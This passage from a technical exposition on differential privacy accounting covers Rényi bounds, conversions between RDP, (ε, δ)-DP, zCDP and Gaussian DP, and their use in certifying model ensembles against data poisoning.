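Laplace noise satisfies pure differential privacy, so its profile levels off. The Gaussian line keeps rising, because the loss has no upper limit.

### A bound on one probability

Let p be the probability of a set S of models on the bank's own data and p′ its probability after an attacker changes a record. Write g and h for the two probability densities. Then

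p′ = ∫ over S of h = ∫ over S of ( h / g^((α−1)/α) ) · g^((α−1)/α)

Hölder's inequality limits the integral of a product by the product of two separate integrals, each raised to a power. With the powers suited to order α, it gives

p′ ≤ ( ∫ over S of h^α·g^(1−α) )^(1/α) · ( ∫ over S of g )^((α−1)/α)

The second integral is p. The first is at most the same integral over all models, which equals e^((α−1)·D_α) and so is at most e^((α−1)ε). Putting these together,

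p′ ≤ ( e^ε·p )^((α−1)/α)

The guarantee also holds with the two datasets swapped, which gives the lower limit p′ ≥ e^(−ε)·p^(α/(α−1)). The upper and lower limits are the K and K⁻¹ that Liu and colleagues use for Rényi differential privacy.

For α = 10 and ε = 0.1, Mironov calculates that a probability of 50% must stay between 41.9% and 58.6%. A probability of 0.1% must stay between 0.042% and 0.218%, which is a much wider range in relative terms. Mironov considers this dependence on the starting probability a drawback, because people have to estimate their baseline risk before they can interpret the guarantee. This adds no work for the bank, which has to estimate the vote shares anyway.

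### How the shape differs from e^ε·p + δ

The Rényi bound has no additive term, so it goes to zero as p does, whereas the (ε, δ) bound never drops below δ. Under the Rényi bound, an outcome that is impossible on clean data therefore remains impossible when the training data is changed.

The next table applies both kinds of bound to the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1. Each entry is the smaller of two upper bounds on a set's probability, one obtained directly and the other from a lower bound on the probability of its complement.

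| Probability before the change | Highest after, from the pair (4.4, 0.00001) | From RDP at order 4 | From the best order for each row | From the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 81% | 14% | 13% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 80% | 52% | 39% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95% | 91% | 84% |

The Rényi bounds are tighter than the published pair's in every row. The pair gives a tighter bound near the point where it touches the curve. For example, it limits an event with probability one in a million to 0.009%, while the best Rényi order limits it to 0.012%. A pair chosen for a particular starting probability, such as (0.78, 0.17) for 10%, also gives a tighter bound than the Rényi orders.

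The best order is higher for rarer outputs. For the Gaussian mechanism and small p, it is √(2·log(1/p))/μ, which is about 6.4 in the first row and 2.1 in the fourth. Order 4 is almost ideal for an event with probability 0.1% but poor for one with probability 10%.

The Hölder bound is especially loose on common outputs. If ε = 0, the two distributions are identical, yet the order-2 bound still allows a probability of 50% to rise to 71%. Mironov lists this as an open problem. The bound is loose because it replaces the integral over S with the integral over all models, to which models outside S also contribute.

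One can avoid part of this slack by working with the whole vote instead of one set at a time. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, restate an earlier lemma of this kind, which they use for noise added to test images. If the top two classes have shares p₁ and p₂, a different class can win only if the divergence between the new vote and the old one is at least

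−log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m ), where m = ( (p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) / 2 )^(1/(1−α))

The divergence here is of the new vote from the old one. Zheng and colleagues write the two in the opposite order, which doesn't matter for a guarantee that covers both directions.

Suppose 90% of the bank's models approve the applicant and 10% refuse, with μ = 1. At order 2, m is 0.18 and the threshold is 1.02. The Gaussian mechanism's divergence at that order is 1, which is below the threshold, so the prediction is safe. The Hölder bound can't certify this prediction because, even at its best order, it only limits the refusing share to 52%.

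### Mechanisms that sometimes fail completely

A mechanism that reveals a record's presence with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, is (0, δ)-differentially private. When it does reveal the record, the privacy loss L is infinite, which makes the average of e^((α−1)·L) infinite however small δ is. The mechanism therefore has infinite Rényi divergence at every order α > 1, and at order 1 as well.

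Many papers, including Mironov's, write the divergence using an average over Q of (P/Q)^α, which is correct only if every output that is possible under P is also possible under Q. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a fair coin as P and a coin that always lands heads as Q. Averaging over Q leaves out tails, so at order 2 the formula gives a divergence of log(1/4), which is negative, but the correct value is infinity.

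A finite Rényi bound at any order above 1 implies an (ε, δ) guarantee for every δ above zero. The reverse is false, as the mechanism that sometimes reveals the record shows. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes approximate differential privacy among the notions that Rényi divergence can express, but it gives only the implication from RDP to approximate differential privacy.

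Mironov counts the ban on total failure as an advantage of RDP, but the ban can also increase the amount of data needed. Bun and Steinke prove that releasing accurate estimates of the counts for k categories requires a dataset that grows with √(log k) under zCDP, whereas the size needn't depend on k under approximate differential privacy. Their remedy is approximate zCDP, which lets the mechanism fail with probability δ and applies the straight-line bound only to the remaining cases.

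### Voting among models trained on separate parts

The distinction matters for data poisoning because the privacy loss of Deep Partition Aggregation can be infinite. In its usual form, this defence splits the training data into N parts, trains a model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each record to a part with a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the record. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by N. Inserting a new record therefore can't move any other record to a different part.

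An altered record can leave one part and enter another, so Levine and Feizi count an alteration as two changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* counts it as one change affecting one part. Counting it as one is safe only if the altered record stays in its part, as it does when an attacker changes a label and the hash uses only the image. Below, R is the number of insertions and deletions.

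If the bank uses one of the N models at random, the privacy loss is infinite with probability R/N, the chance of picking a changed part, and zero otherwise. The (0, R/N) guarantee gives K(x) = x + R/N, so the prediction is safe if

p₁ − R/N > p₂ + R/N

In other words, the winner must lead by more than 2R votes. If 90 of 100 models approve the applicant and 10 refuse, the lead is 80, so the bank can certify 39 insertions or deletions. Levine and Feizi count votes directly and certify the same number, or 40 if their tie-breaking rule favours the winner, so the privacy argument certifies at most one change fewer.

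The bank can count all 100 votes instead of picking a part at random, so it knows p₁ and p₂ exactly and needs no confidence interval. This requires training each model deterministically, which Levine and Feizi do by sorting the records and fixing the random seeds. With this defence, they certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions.

RDP of any order above 1 gives no certificate for this mechanism because ε is infinite. The ceiling on every probability is therefore 1 and the floor is 0, even if the vote is unanimous and the attacker changes a single record. ε would be infinite even if the mechanism released only an answer instead of a whole model. A 90–10 vote and an 89–11 vote have a finite divergence, but a privacy guarantee has to cover every dataset, including one where the vote is 100–0. Changing one record there can make a previously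 impossible answer possible, which makes the divergence infinite.

The same problem arises if the bank combines the defence with another source of noise, because adding a finite loss to an infinite one still gives an infinite loss. The privacy profile of the combination is easy to compute. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that if the other mechanism has profile δ_b(ε), the combination has profile R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε). With 100 parts, one changed record and Gaussian noise with μ = 1 on the applicant's data, δ at ε = 1 rises only from 0.127 to 0.136.

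Approximate zCDP also works. Once the bank sets aside the R affected parts, the remaining choices are identical under both datasets, so the defence satisfies approximate zCDP with δ = R/N and ρ = 0. The Rényi part adds nothing to the certificate, which comes entirely from δ.

### Orders below 1

The divergence formula also works for orders between 0 and 1, though Mironov's definition of RDP excludes them. The factor α − 1 is then negative, so an infinite loss contributes e^(−∞) = 0 to the average instead of infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence at these orders is infinite only if the two distributions have no outputs in common.

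For the partition ensemble, the average is 1 − R/N, the probability of picking an unaffected part, so the divergence is −log(1 − R/N)/(1 − α). With 100 parts and one change, the divergence is 0.02 at order 1/2.

This is enough for a certificate. Post-processing can't increase the divergence at these orders either, so the divergence between the two votes is no larger than the divergence between the two mechanisms. At order 1/2, with p the approving share before the change and p′ the share after it, this means

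√(p·p′) + √((1 − p)(1 − p′)) ≥ 1 − R/N

If 90 of 100 models approve the applicant, this bound guarantees that the share stays at or above 80% after one change, while the true limit is 89%. Setting p′ to one half makes the left side 0.894, so the prediction is safe for up to 10 changes. No other order between 0 and 1 certifies more than 10. The (0, R/N) guarantee certifies 39, and orders above 1 certify none.

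Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the Rényi divergences at any two orders between 0 and 1 differ by at most a constant factor that depends only on the orders. These divergences stay small when a mechanism very rarely reveals a record, so a bound at these orders, unlike ordinary RDP, can't rule out complete failures.

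## Converting between the two definitions

Training software often records privacy loss as Rényi bounds, because these are easy to add over many steps, and then reports an (ε, δ) pair. Below, ε_α is the Rényi bound at order α, and ε without a subscript is part of an (ε, δ) pair.

The running example is the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Its Rényi bound is ε_α = α/2. Its exact profile gives ε = 4.38, so any valid conversion from the Rényi bounds must give an ε of at least 4.38.

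### Mironov's rule

Choose one order α. The Rényi bound limits the average of e^((α−1)·L), where L is the privacy loss, to e^((α−1)·ε_α). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds t with probability at most m/t. Applying it here gives

P[L > ε] ≤ e^((α−1)·(ε_α − ε))

If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the rule that Mironov published:

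ε = ε_α + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The first term usually rises with the order and the second falls, so an intermediate order gives the smallest ε. In the example, the best order is 5.80, where ε_α is 2.90 and the second term is 2.40. The total is 5.30, compared with the exact value of 4.38. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, from October 2026, still gives this rule, which is valid but looser than necessary.

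The derivation overestimates δ in two steps. First, it bounds δ by the probability that the loss exceeds ε. At the true value ε = 4.38, this probability is about 0.00005, five times the exact δ, which weights each output with loss L > ε by only 1 − e^(ε−L). Second, it bounds this probability using Markov's inequality, which gives about 0.0005 even at the best order, a further factor of ten.

### The sharper rule

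Both steps can be replaced by one. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, apply the Rényi bound directly to the fraction 1 − e^(ε−L). They look for the smallest constant c such that

max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) ≤ c·e^((α−1)·L) for every L

The two sides touch at L = ε + log(α/(α − 1)), which gives c = (1/α)·(1 − 1/α)^(α−1)·e^(−(α−1)·ε). Averaging both sides over the outputs bounds δ:

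δ ≤ (1/α)·(1 − 1/α)^(α−1)·e^((α−1)·(ε_α − ε))

Mironov's rule has the same exponential without the factor in front. Solving for ε gives

ε = ε_α + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1)

In the example, the sharper rule lowers ε from 5.30 to 4.73, and the best order is 5.43. At that order, the extra factor makes δ about 13 times smaller for the same ε. The new ε is slightly lower than the 4.76 obtained from the exact probability of a loss above ε. This is because the sharper rule recovers the partial counting of outputs, which in this example lowers ε more than knowing the tail probability exactly.

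Balle and colleagues had derived the same formula geometrically. The Rényi bound on a single probability, K(p) = (e^(ε_α)·p)^((α−1)/α), is a concave curve, while an (ε, δ) pair gives the straight line e^ε·p + δ. The pair is valid if its line never falls below the curve. Mironov's line leaves a wide gap above the curve. Where the curve is at δ, the line is at 2δ. Balle and colleagues lower the line until it touches the curve.

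In the example, the line touches the curve at a probability of about one in 2.5 million, so it is better to use the Rényi curve directly for a vote share.

### The best possible rule for one order

The sharper rule still doesn't use all of the Rényi bound. Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, found the rule that does. They first merge all outputs with a loss of at least ε into one outcome and all other outputs into a second. Merging is post-processing, so it can't increase the Rényi divergence, and it leaves δ at that ε unchanged. The worst case is therefore always a mechanism with two outcomes, like the unreliable alarm.

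Let the alarm sound with probability p if the record is present and q if it is absent. Its δ at ε is p − e^ε·q, so q must equal e^(−ε)·(p − δ). Putting this into the Rényi divergence and choosing the p that makes it smallest gives

γ(ε, δ) = ε + log(M)/(α − 1)

M = min over p between δ and 1 of [ p^α·(p − δ)^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α·(e^ε − p + δ)^(1−α) ]

A mechanism can have a given δ at ε only if its Rényi divergence is at least γ(ε, δ). A Rényi bound ε_α therefore converts to the smallest ε at which γ(ε, δ) reaches ε_α. The minimum over p that gives γ has no simple closed form, but Asoodeh and colleagues show that finding it is a convex problem, which a computer solves easily.

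The first term in the brackets comes from the alarm sounding and the second from the alarm staying silent. Without the second term, the best p is αδ and the formula reduces to the sharper rule. In the example, the second term is so small that including it lowers ε by only about a millionth.

An example shows why no rule can do better from this order alone. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.0054% if the record is present and 0.000039% if it is absent. At order 5.43, the alarm has the same Rényi divergence as the Gaussian mechanism, 2.715, and at δ = 0.00001 it needs ε = 4.73. Any rule that uses only this divergence must therefore give an ε of at least 4.73. Riess and colleagues proved that using every order at once also has a limit.

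Canonne and colleagues implemented both the sharper rule and the best possible one. In the settings they cared about, the two rules gave very similar results, but the best possible rule was numerically unstable when δ was small. The sharper rule, which is also simpler, is therefore usually the practical choice.

The difference is larger when δ is large. This matters for certificates because the (ε, δ) pair that suits a two-class vote under this mechanism has a δ of about 0.24. The next table gives the ε from each method at the order that makes it smallest.

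| Method | ε at δ = 0.00001 | ε at δ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mironov's rule | 5.30 | 2.19 |
| Exact probability that the loss exceeds ε | 4.76 | 1.21 |
| Sharper rule | 4.73 | 1.02 |
| Best possible rule for one order | 4.73 | 0.89 |
| Exact profile | 4.38 | 0.49 |

At δ = 0.24, the sharper rule certifies a two-class prediction if the rival class starts with at most 9.3% of the vote. The best possible rule for a single Rényi order raises that limit to 10.7%, so it certifies a 90–10 vote on the loan applicant, while the sharper rule does not.

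A better conversion also allows more training for the same ε. Asoodeh and colleagues compared their bounds with Mironov's rule for up to 1,000 releases with Gaussian noise at σ = 20 and δ = 0.00001. Their bounds lowered ε by as much as 0.75, or allowed about 100 more releases for the same ε when ε was above 6. The gain requires no change to the mechanism, and the sharper rule alone accounts for nearly all of it.

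### Choosing the order

Each order in an RDP profile gives a valid ε for the same δ, so one can compute ε at every order and keep the smallest. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) includes this minimum in its statement of Mironov's rule, but uses the tighter conversions in its experiments.

For a Gaussian mechanism, or any mechanism whose profile is the straight line ρα, Mironov's rule has a closed-form minimum:

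ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·log(1/δ)), at order 1 + √(log(1/δ)/ρ)

The sharper rule has no such formula, but finding the best order is still quick. Canonne and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, exactly one order minimizes δ, and that it lies between (ε + ρ)/(2ρ) and the larger of (ε + ρ + 1)/(2ρ) and 2. In the example, with ε = 4.38, the best order is between 4.88 and 5.88.

For more complicated mechanisms, software usually takes the best order from a fixed list. Any list gives a valid ε, but a sparse one gives a larger ε. With the sharper rule, whole-number orders give 4.75 in the example, 0.02 above the value at the best order, 5.43. Powers of two give 5.09 because 5.43 falls between 4 and 8, and this increase cancels more than half of the reduction in ε from the sharper rule.

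A list of orders that stops too early can loosen the bound more. If the noise is 100 times as large as the change one record can cause (μ = 0.01) and the list ends at order 32, the sharper rule gives ε = 0.23, although a longer list would give 0.031 at an order of about 340. Mironov's rule gives 0.37 at order 32. Almost all of that is the term log(1/δ)/(α − 1), which doesn't depend on the mechanism, so the rule would give ε = 0.37 even for a mechanism that doesn't use the data.

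Asoodeh and colleagues have a second closed-form bound that avoids this problem:

ε ≤ log( 1 + (e^((α−1)·ε_α) − 1)/(αδ) )/(α − 1)

It goes to zero as ε_α does. For the list of orders that ends at 32, it gives 0.16 and the best possible rule gives 0.13. Both are several times the 0.031 available at a higher order, so extending the list helps more than improving the formula.

### From one (ε, δ) pair to a Rényi bound

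A single (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above zero, however small, does not imply a finite Rényi bound at any order above 1. The same guarantee also holds for a mechanism that reveals a record with probability δ, and that mechanism's Rényi divergence is infinite at every such order.

Ruling out outputs that reveal the record with certainty doesn't bound the Rényi divergence either. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.00001 if the record is present and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if it is absent. The alarm never gives certainty, and it satisfies approximate differential privacy with δ = 0.00001 for every ε. Its Rényi divergence at order 2 is about 207, and this grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

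*Solo* (2021), a tool that checks the privacy of computer programs, offers conversions from pure differential privacy to both RDP and (ε, δ)-DP, and from RDP to (ε, δ)-DP, but none from (ε, δ)-DP to RDP.

Pure differential privacy does convert to a Rényi guarantee, because it caps the privacy loss at ε for every output. Bun and Steinke showed that it implies ε_α ≤ αε²/2 at order α. For ε = 0.1, this gives 0.05 at order 10, which is half the cap.

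### From the whole curve to every Rényi bound

The full trade-off function is enough to recover the Rényi divergence at every order. Asoodeh and colleagues prove a formula that uses the slope of the curve. If every output that is possible under one dataset is possible under the other, it becomes

e^((α−1)·D_α) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of |f′(a)|^(1−α) da

The formula works because the absolute value of the trade-off function's slope at each point is the ratio of the two probabilities for the outputs at the edge of the best test. Integrating the αth power of that ratio gives the average that defines the Rényi divergence. For the Gaussian mechanism, the slope at a has absolute value e^(μz − μ²/2), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − a). The integral is then an average over a standard normal z and equals e^(α(α−1)·μ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives αμ²/2, the exact Rényi profile.

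The same formula can be written in terms of the privacy profile. If δ(ε) is the same in both directions, as it is for Gaussian noise,

e^((α−1)·D_α) = 1 + α(α − 1)·∫ from 0 to ∞ of ( e^((α−1)·ε) + e^(−α·ε) )·δ(ε) dε

For μ = 1 and order 2, the integral is 0.859. Multiplying by 2 and adding 1 gives e, so the divergence is 1, the correct value. When different pairs of datasets determine different parts of a mechanism's profile, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence.

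This version also shows why a single (ε, δ) pair with δ > 0 gives no finite Rényi bound. The weight on δ(ε) grows like e^((α−1)·ε), so the integral is finite only if δ(ε) shrinks faster than the weight grows. A single pair guarantees only that δ(ε) doesn't rise at larger ε. Because of this growth, recovering Rényi bounds at high orders takes a very accurate profile. At order 10, most of the integral for the Gaussian mechanism comes from values of ε around 9, where δ is about 10⁻¹⁸. A profile known only down to δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives no finite bound at any order above 1 unless something else limits the privacy loss.

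### Partial results when the loss is capped

Such a limit often exists. *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) studies systems in which each person adds noise to their own report and a shuffler then randomly reorders the reports. The individual noise caps the privacy loss at some ε₀. Shuffling makes large losses rare, but the known bounds on their probability hold only when δ is above some very small value.

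Their theorem covers this case. Suppose that, for every δ above δ_min, the privacy loss is larger in size than s·√(log(1/δ)) with probability at most 2δ, where s measures the spread of the loss. Suppose also that the loss never exceeds ε₀ in size. If δ_min is at most e^(−αε₀)·α²s²/4, then

D_α ≤ 3α²s²/(α − 1)

For example, with ε₀ = 2 and s = 0.1, the theorem gives a bound of 0.33 at order 10 if the tail condition holds down to a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The cap alone gives a bound of 2. The paper's erratum concerns an error in its shuffling bounds that doesn't affect this theorem.

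The tail condition is somewhat stronger than a family of (ε, δ) pairs with the same parameters, though Feldman and colleagues note that such a family also works with slightly adjusted constants. If the condition holds for every δ above zero, the cap on the loss is unnecessary and the constant 3 drops to 2.

The theorem's constants are loose, so it is better suited to showing how a bound scales than to computing a certificate. For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, the tail condition holds with s² ≈ 2.06. At order 10, the theorem then gives a Rényi bound of about 46, while the true divergence is 5.

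## What a conversion from Rényi bounds must lose

For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best conversion from a single Rényi order gives ε = 4.73, while the true value is 4.38. Using every order at once still gives 4.73. This is puzzling, because the Rényi divergences at all orders usually determine the privacy loss completely.

### Exact divergences determine the curve

The Rényi divergence of order α is defined from the average of e^((α−1)·L), where L is the privacy loss. For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, this average is e^(α(α−1)/2) at every order α. Only the normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1 has these averages, so knowing their exact values is enough to work out the distribution of the loss, and from it the exact privacy profile.

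Chourasia, Javaid and Sikdar (2024), in *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy*, show how to do this for other mechanisms. The integral that gives the Rényi divergences from the privacy profile is a Laplace transform, which has a known inverse. The inverse recovers δ(ε) exactly if the divergence is finite over some range of orders. It uses the divergence at complex orders, such as 2 + 3i. The divergence at these orders is easy to compute for the Gaussian mechanism because the formula α/2 still holds.

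The loss therefore comes from using upper bounds, not from the Rényi divergences themselves, because many mechanisms can satisfy the same bounds in an RDP profile.

### Another mechanism under the same bounds

Randomised response is one such mechanism. It reports a secret bit correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the log-odds of a correct report. With t = 1, the report is correct 73.1% of the time. The next table compares the Rényi divergences of randomised response, calculated from Mironov's formula, with those of the Gaussian mechanism.

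| Mechanism | Order 0.5 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, t = 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Randomised response has a smaller Rényi divergence than the Gaussian mechanism at every order, so it satisfies every Rényi bound that the Gaussian mechanism does. But an attacker can guess the dataset correctly from its output 73.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best balanced guess against the Gaussian mechanism.

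Dong and colleagues found this example, and *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2021) used it to show that the loss is unavoidable. At δ = 0.3, the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 0.277 and randomised response has ε = 0.471. Both mechanisms satisfy the Rényi bound α/2, so a conversion that uses only this bound must give an ε of at least 0.471 for both.

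Treating the bound α/2 as an exact divergence can produce a false guarantee. Applying the inverse Laplace transform to it would give the Gaussian curve, which has δ = 0.383 at ε = 0, but if the mechanism were randomised response, its true δ would be 0.462.

A conversion loses information even when the RDP profile is exact. Suppose the bank publishes a statistic about its loans table with Gaussian noise (μ = 1) and a bit about its customers table through randomised response (t = 1). One changed record affects only one of the tables. At each order α, the RDP profile is the larger of the two divergences. This is the Gaussian divergence, α/2. But the mechanism isn't 1-GDP, because a change to the customers table is easier to detect than 1-GDP allows.

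Chourasia and colleagues state that if one pair of distributions has a lower privacy profile than another at every ε, it also has a lower Rényi divergence at every order above 1. The reverse is false. For example, the profile of randomised response starts above the Gaussian profile and ends below it. Its δ is zero from ε = 1 upwards, while the Gaussian δ at ε = 1 is 0.127.

### Why two outcomes can be worse than many

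The Gaussian mechanism has infinitely many possible outputs, and the answer to any yes-or-no question about the output keeps only part of the mechanism's divergence. When its divergence at order 2 is 1, the answer to the most revealing yes-or-no question has a divergence of only 0.66. Randomised response outputs only yes or no, so the answer to a single question keeps all of its divergence.

A certificate is about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the model approves our loan applicant. The divergence that an RDP profile permits could all come from a change in the probabilities of the answers to that question.

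Yes-or-no questions about a mechanism's output are enough to check whether it is (ε, δ)-DP. Balle and colleagues proved that no fixed number of possible answers is enough to determine the Rényi divergence between every pair of distributions.

### The best possible conversion

Riess and colleagues found exactly how much an RDP profile implies about the trade-off curve. Their argument has four steps.

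1. Reduce any test to one bit. Someone sees the output and guesses "D" or "D′". If the test has false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, the guess is "D′" with probability a under D and 1 − b under D′. Guessing is post-processing, so the divergence between these two distributions of guesses is at most ε_α, the mechanism's Rényi bound at order α.

2. Find the error rates that each order allows. For an order above 1, a and b must satisfy

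 a^α·(1 − b)^(1−α) + (1 − a)^α·b^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)·ε_α)

 and the same inequality with the two datasets swapped. For an order below 1, the left side must be at least as large as the right side instead. Let f_α(a) be the smallest b that order α allows.

3. Combine the orders. A mechanism that satisfies the whole profile must obey every order's inequalities, so its false-negative rate is at least

 f(a) = max over α ≥ 0.5 of f_α(a)

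4. Show that no rule can do better. Pick any a and build a mechanism that outputs a single bit, which is 1 with probability a under D and 1 − f(a) under D′. These error rates satisfy the inequalities at every order. Since the output is already one bit, the inequalities describe its divergences exactly, so the mechanism satisfies the whole profile. Its false-negative rate at a is f(a). Any rule that promised a higher rate would be wrong about this mechanism.

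The mechanism in the fourth step is the unreliable alarm from earlier sections, a version of randomised response in which the two kinds of error can have different probabilities. For μ = 1 and a = 10%, the alarm sounds about 48% of the time with the record present and 10% without it. It satisfies the bound α/2 at every order. So if 10% of the bank's models refuse the applicant, the RDP profile alone can't rule out that changing one record raises this share to 48%. The Gaussian curve limits it to 39%.

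The next table compares the best possible conversion with the Hölder bound, the simpler formula that applies a Rényi bound directly to one probability.

| Probability before the change | Highest after, from the Hölder bound at its best order | From the best possible conversion | From the full Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 52% | 48% | 39% |
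| 50% | 91% | 89% | 84% |

No conversion can improve much on the Hölder bound for rare outcomes. For common outcomes, the best conversion closes up to about a third of the gap between the Hölder bound and the Gaussian curve. In a two-class vote, the limit on the rival's share stays at 10.7%, the same as under the best rule for a single Rényi order.

At each point on the combined curve, one order sets the bound, and that order's own curve has the same slope there. The straight line for an (ε, δ) pair therefore touches both curves at the same point, so using all the orders doesn't improve on ε = 4.73.

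Zhu and colleagues had already proposed this rule and conjectured that it was optimal for every RDP profile and every false-positive rate. Chourasia and colleagues, however, thought that combining single-order conversions was unlikely to give a tight bound, and expected that a tight one would need complex orders. Complex orders do matter for recovering a curve from exact divergences, but Riess and colleagues proved that taking the maximum is enough to get a tight bound from upper bounds at real orders.

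The rule is also fast to compute. Riess and colleagues evaluate it for a thousand values of a in a few hundred milliseconds, using a grid of about a hundred orders between 0.5 and 100.

### Why orders below 1 matter

Zhu and colleagues noticed that orders between 0 and 1, which Mironov's definition of RDP excludes, can tighten the conversion. Lower orders give more weight to typical outputs, which matter most when a test has similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

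A randomised response that is right 74.0% of the time satisfies the bound α/2 at every order above 1. At order 0.5, its divergence is 0.261, which exceeds the Gaussian mechanism's 0.25. Including order 0.5 therefore rules it out, and the most accurate randomised response that remains is right 73.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for the Gaussian mechanism is 69.1%, so including the orders below 1 removes only a small part of the loss here.

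With μ = 1, orders below 1 determine the bound only for starting probabilities between about 17% and 38%. The two-class limit of 10.7% is outside this range and comes from an order near 1.5, so orders below 1 wouldn't help the bank certify its applicant.

Orders below 0.5 add no new constraints. The divergence from P to Q at order 0.3 is always 3/7 of the divergence from Q to P at order 0.7. Since the privacy guarantee covers both directions, the two orders impose the same constraint.

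### Why randomised response comes back exactly

The same conversion loses nothing for randomised response that reports both values of the bit with the same accuracy. Riess and colleagues prove that, in this case, the conversion recovers the mechanism's exact trade-off curve from its exact RDP profile.

The curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, where both error rates equal the probability of a false report. With t = 1, that is 26.9%. Every order gives the corner exactly, because reducing a one-bit output to one bit changes nothing. The lines come from the limit of very high orders, where the inequality in step 2 becomes

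1 − a ≤ e^t·b

This is the bound from pure differential privacy with ε = t, and randomised response meets it exactly.

The conversion loss therefore depends on the mechanism. Riess and colleagues leave open which other mechanisms have a small loss. The loss is not small for the Gaussian mechanism, which has the simplest RDP profile.

### From zCDP to Gaussian DP

Many analyses report only the zCDP parameter ρ, which bounds the Rényi divergence by ρα at every order α above 1. Readers may want to convert ρ into a Gaussian DP parameter μ, which is easier to interpret. Dong and colleagues showed that every μ-GDP mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2. However, a ρ-zCDP mechanism does not always satisfy GDP with μ = √(2ρ), and randomised response is again a counterexample.

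Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, found the smallest μ that holds for every mechanism with a given ρ:

μ = 2·Φ⁻¹( 1/(1 + e^(−t)) ), where t solves ρ = t·tanh(t/2)

Randomised response with log-odds t has exactly this ρ and exactly this μ, so no smaller μ would be valid for all mechanisms.

To show that the formula holds for every other mechanism, they suppose that some mechanism is not μ-GDP. Some test must then distinguish its outputs better than any test can distinguish N(0,1) from N(μ,1). The test's result is one bit, and they show that its Rényi divergence exceeds ρα at an order α chosen from the test's error rates, so the mechanism can't satisfy ρ-zCDP. The hard part is proving that, among all bits that are equally easy to distinguish on the Gaussian scale, the one with equal error rates, which is randomised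 response, needs the smallest ρ.

The Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has ρ = 1/2. Solving t·tanh(t/2) = 1/2 gives t ≈ 1.044. Randomised response with this t gives the true answer 74.0% of the time, and doubling Φ⁻¹(0.740) ≈ 0.642 gives μ ≈ 1.28. Converting the guarantee to zCDP and back therefore makes μ about 28% larger, even though the mechanism is the same.

Chen and colleagues also prove simple limits on the answer:

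√(πρ) ≤ μ ≤ √(8ρ)

Substituting ρ = μ²/2 shows that a round trip multiplies μ by between √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and 2. The factor is smallest for strong privacy. A μ of 0.1 becomes 0.125, a μ of 3 becomes 4.65 and a μ of 6 becomes 11.1. The factor gets close to 2 only when the original guarantee already gave almost no protection.

These limits also mean that if no μ-GDP method can estimate a quantity beyond a certain accuracy, a similar bound holds under zCDP, with the privacy parameter changed by a constant factor.

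The value 1.28 uses only orders above 1, the range zCDP covers. Adding the orders from 0.5 to 1 in the Gaussian mechanism's full profile lowers it to about 1.26. Summarising the result as a single μ also loosens the bound. For a starting probability of 1%, the curve for μ = 1.28 allows a rise to 14.9%, while the best possible conversion allows only 12.5%. In a two-class vote, the μ = 1.28 curve certifies a rival share of up to 9.96%, so it narrowly fails on a 90–10 vote that the best possible conversion certifies.

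A bound at a single Rényi order does not imply any finite μ. If the divergence at order 2 is at most 1, changing the training data can raise an event's probability from a tiny p to roughly √(e·p). For any finite μ, this exceeds what the Gaussian curve allows once p is small enough.

### What extra knowledge removes the loss

The conversion loses nothing if the bank knows that its mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a quantity that one record can change by only a limited amount. This rules out randomised response, and ρ = 1/2 then means that μ is exactly 1.

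Using other facts about a mechanism can avoid part of the loss. The exponential mechanism, for example, chooses an option at random, favouring those with higher scores, and its privacy loss between any two neighbouring datasets stays within an interval of fixed width. Chen and colleagues convert this property directly to Gaussian DP. For a width of 5, the direct conversion gives μ ≈ 2.87, while going through the best available zCDP bound gives about 3.11.

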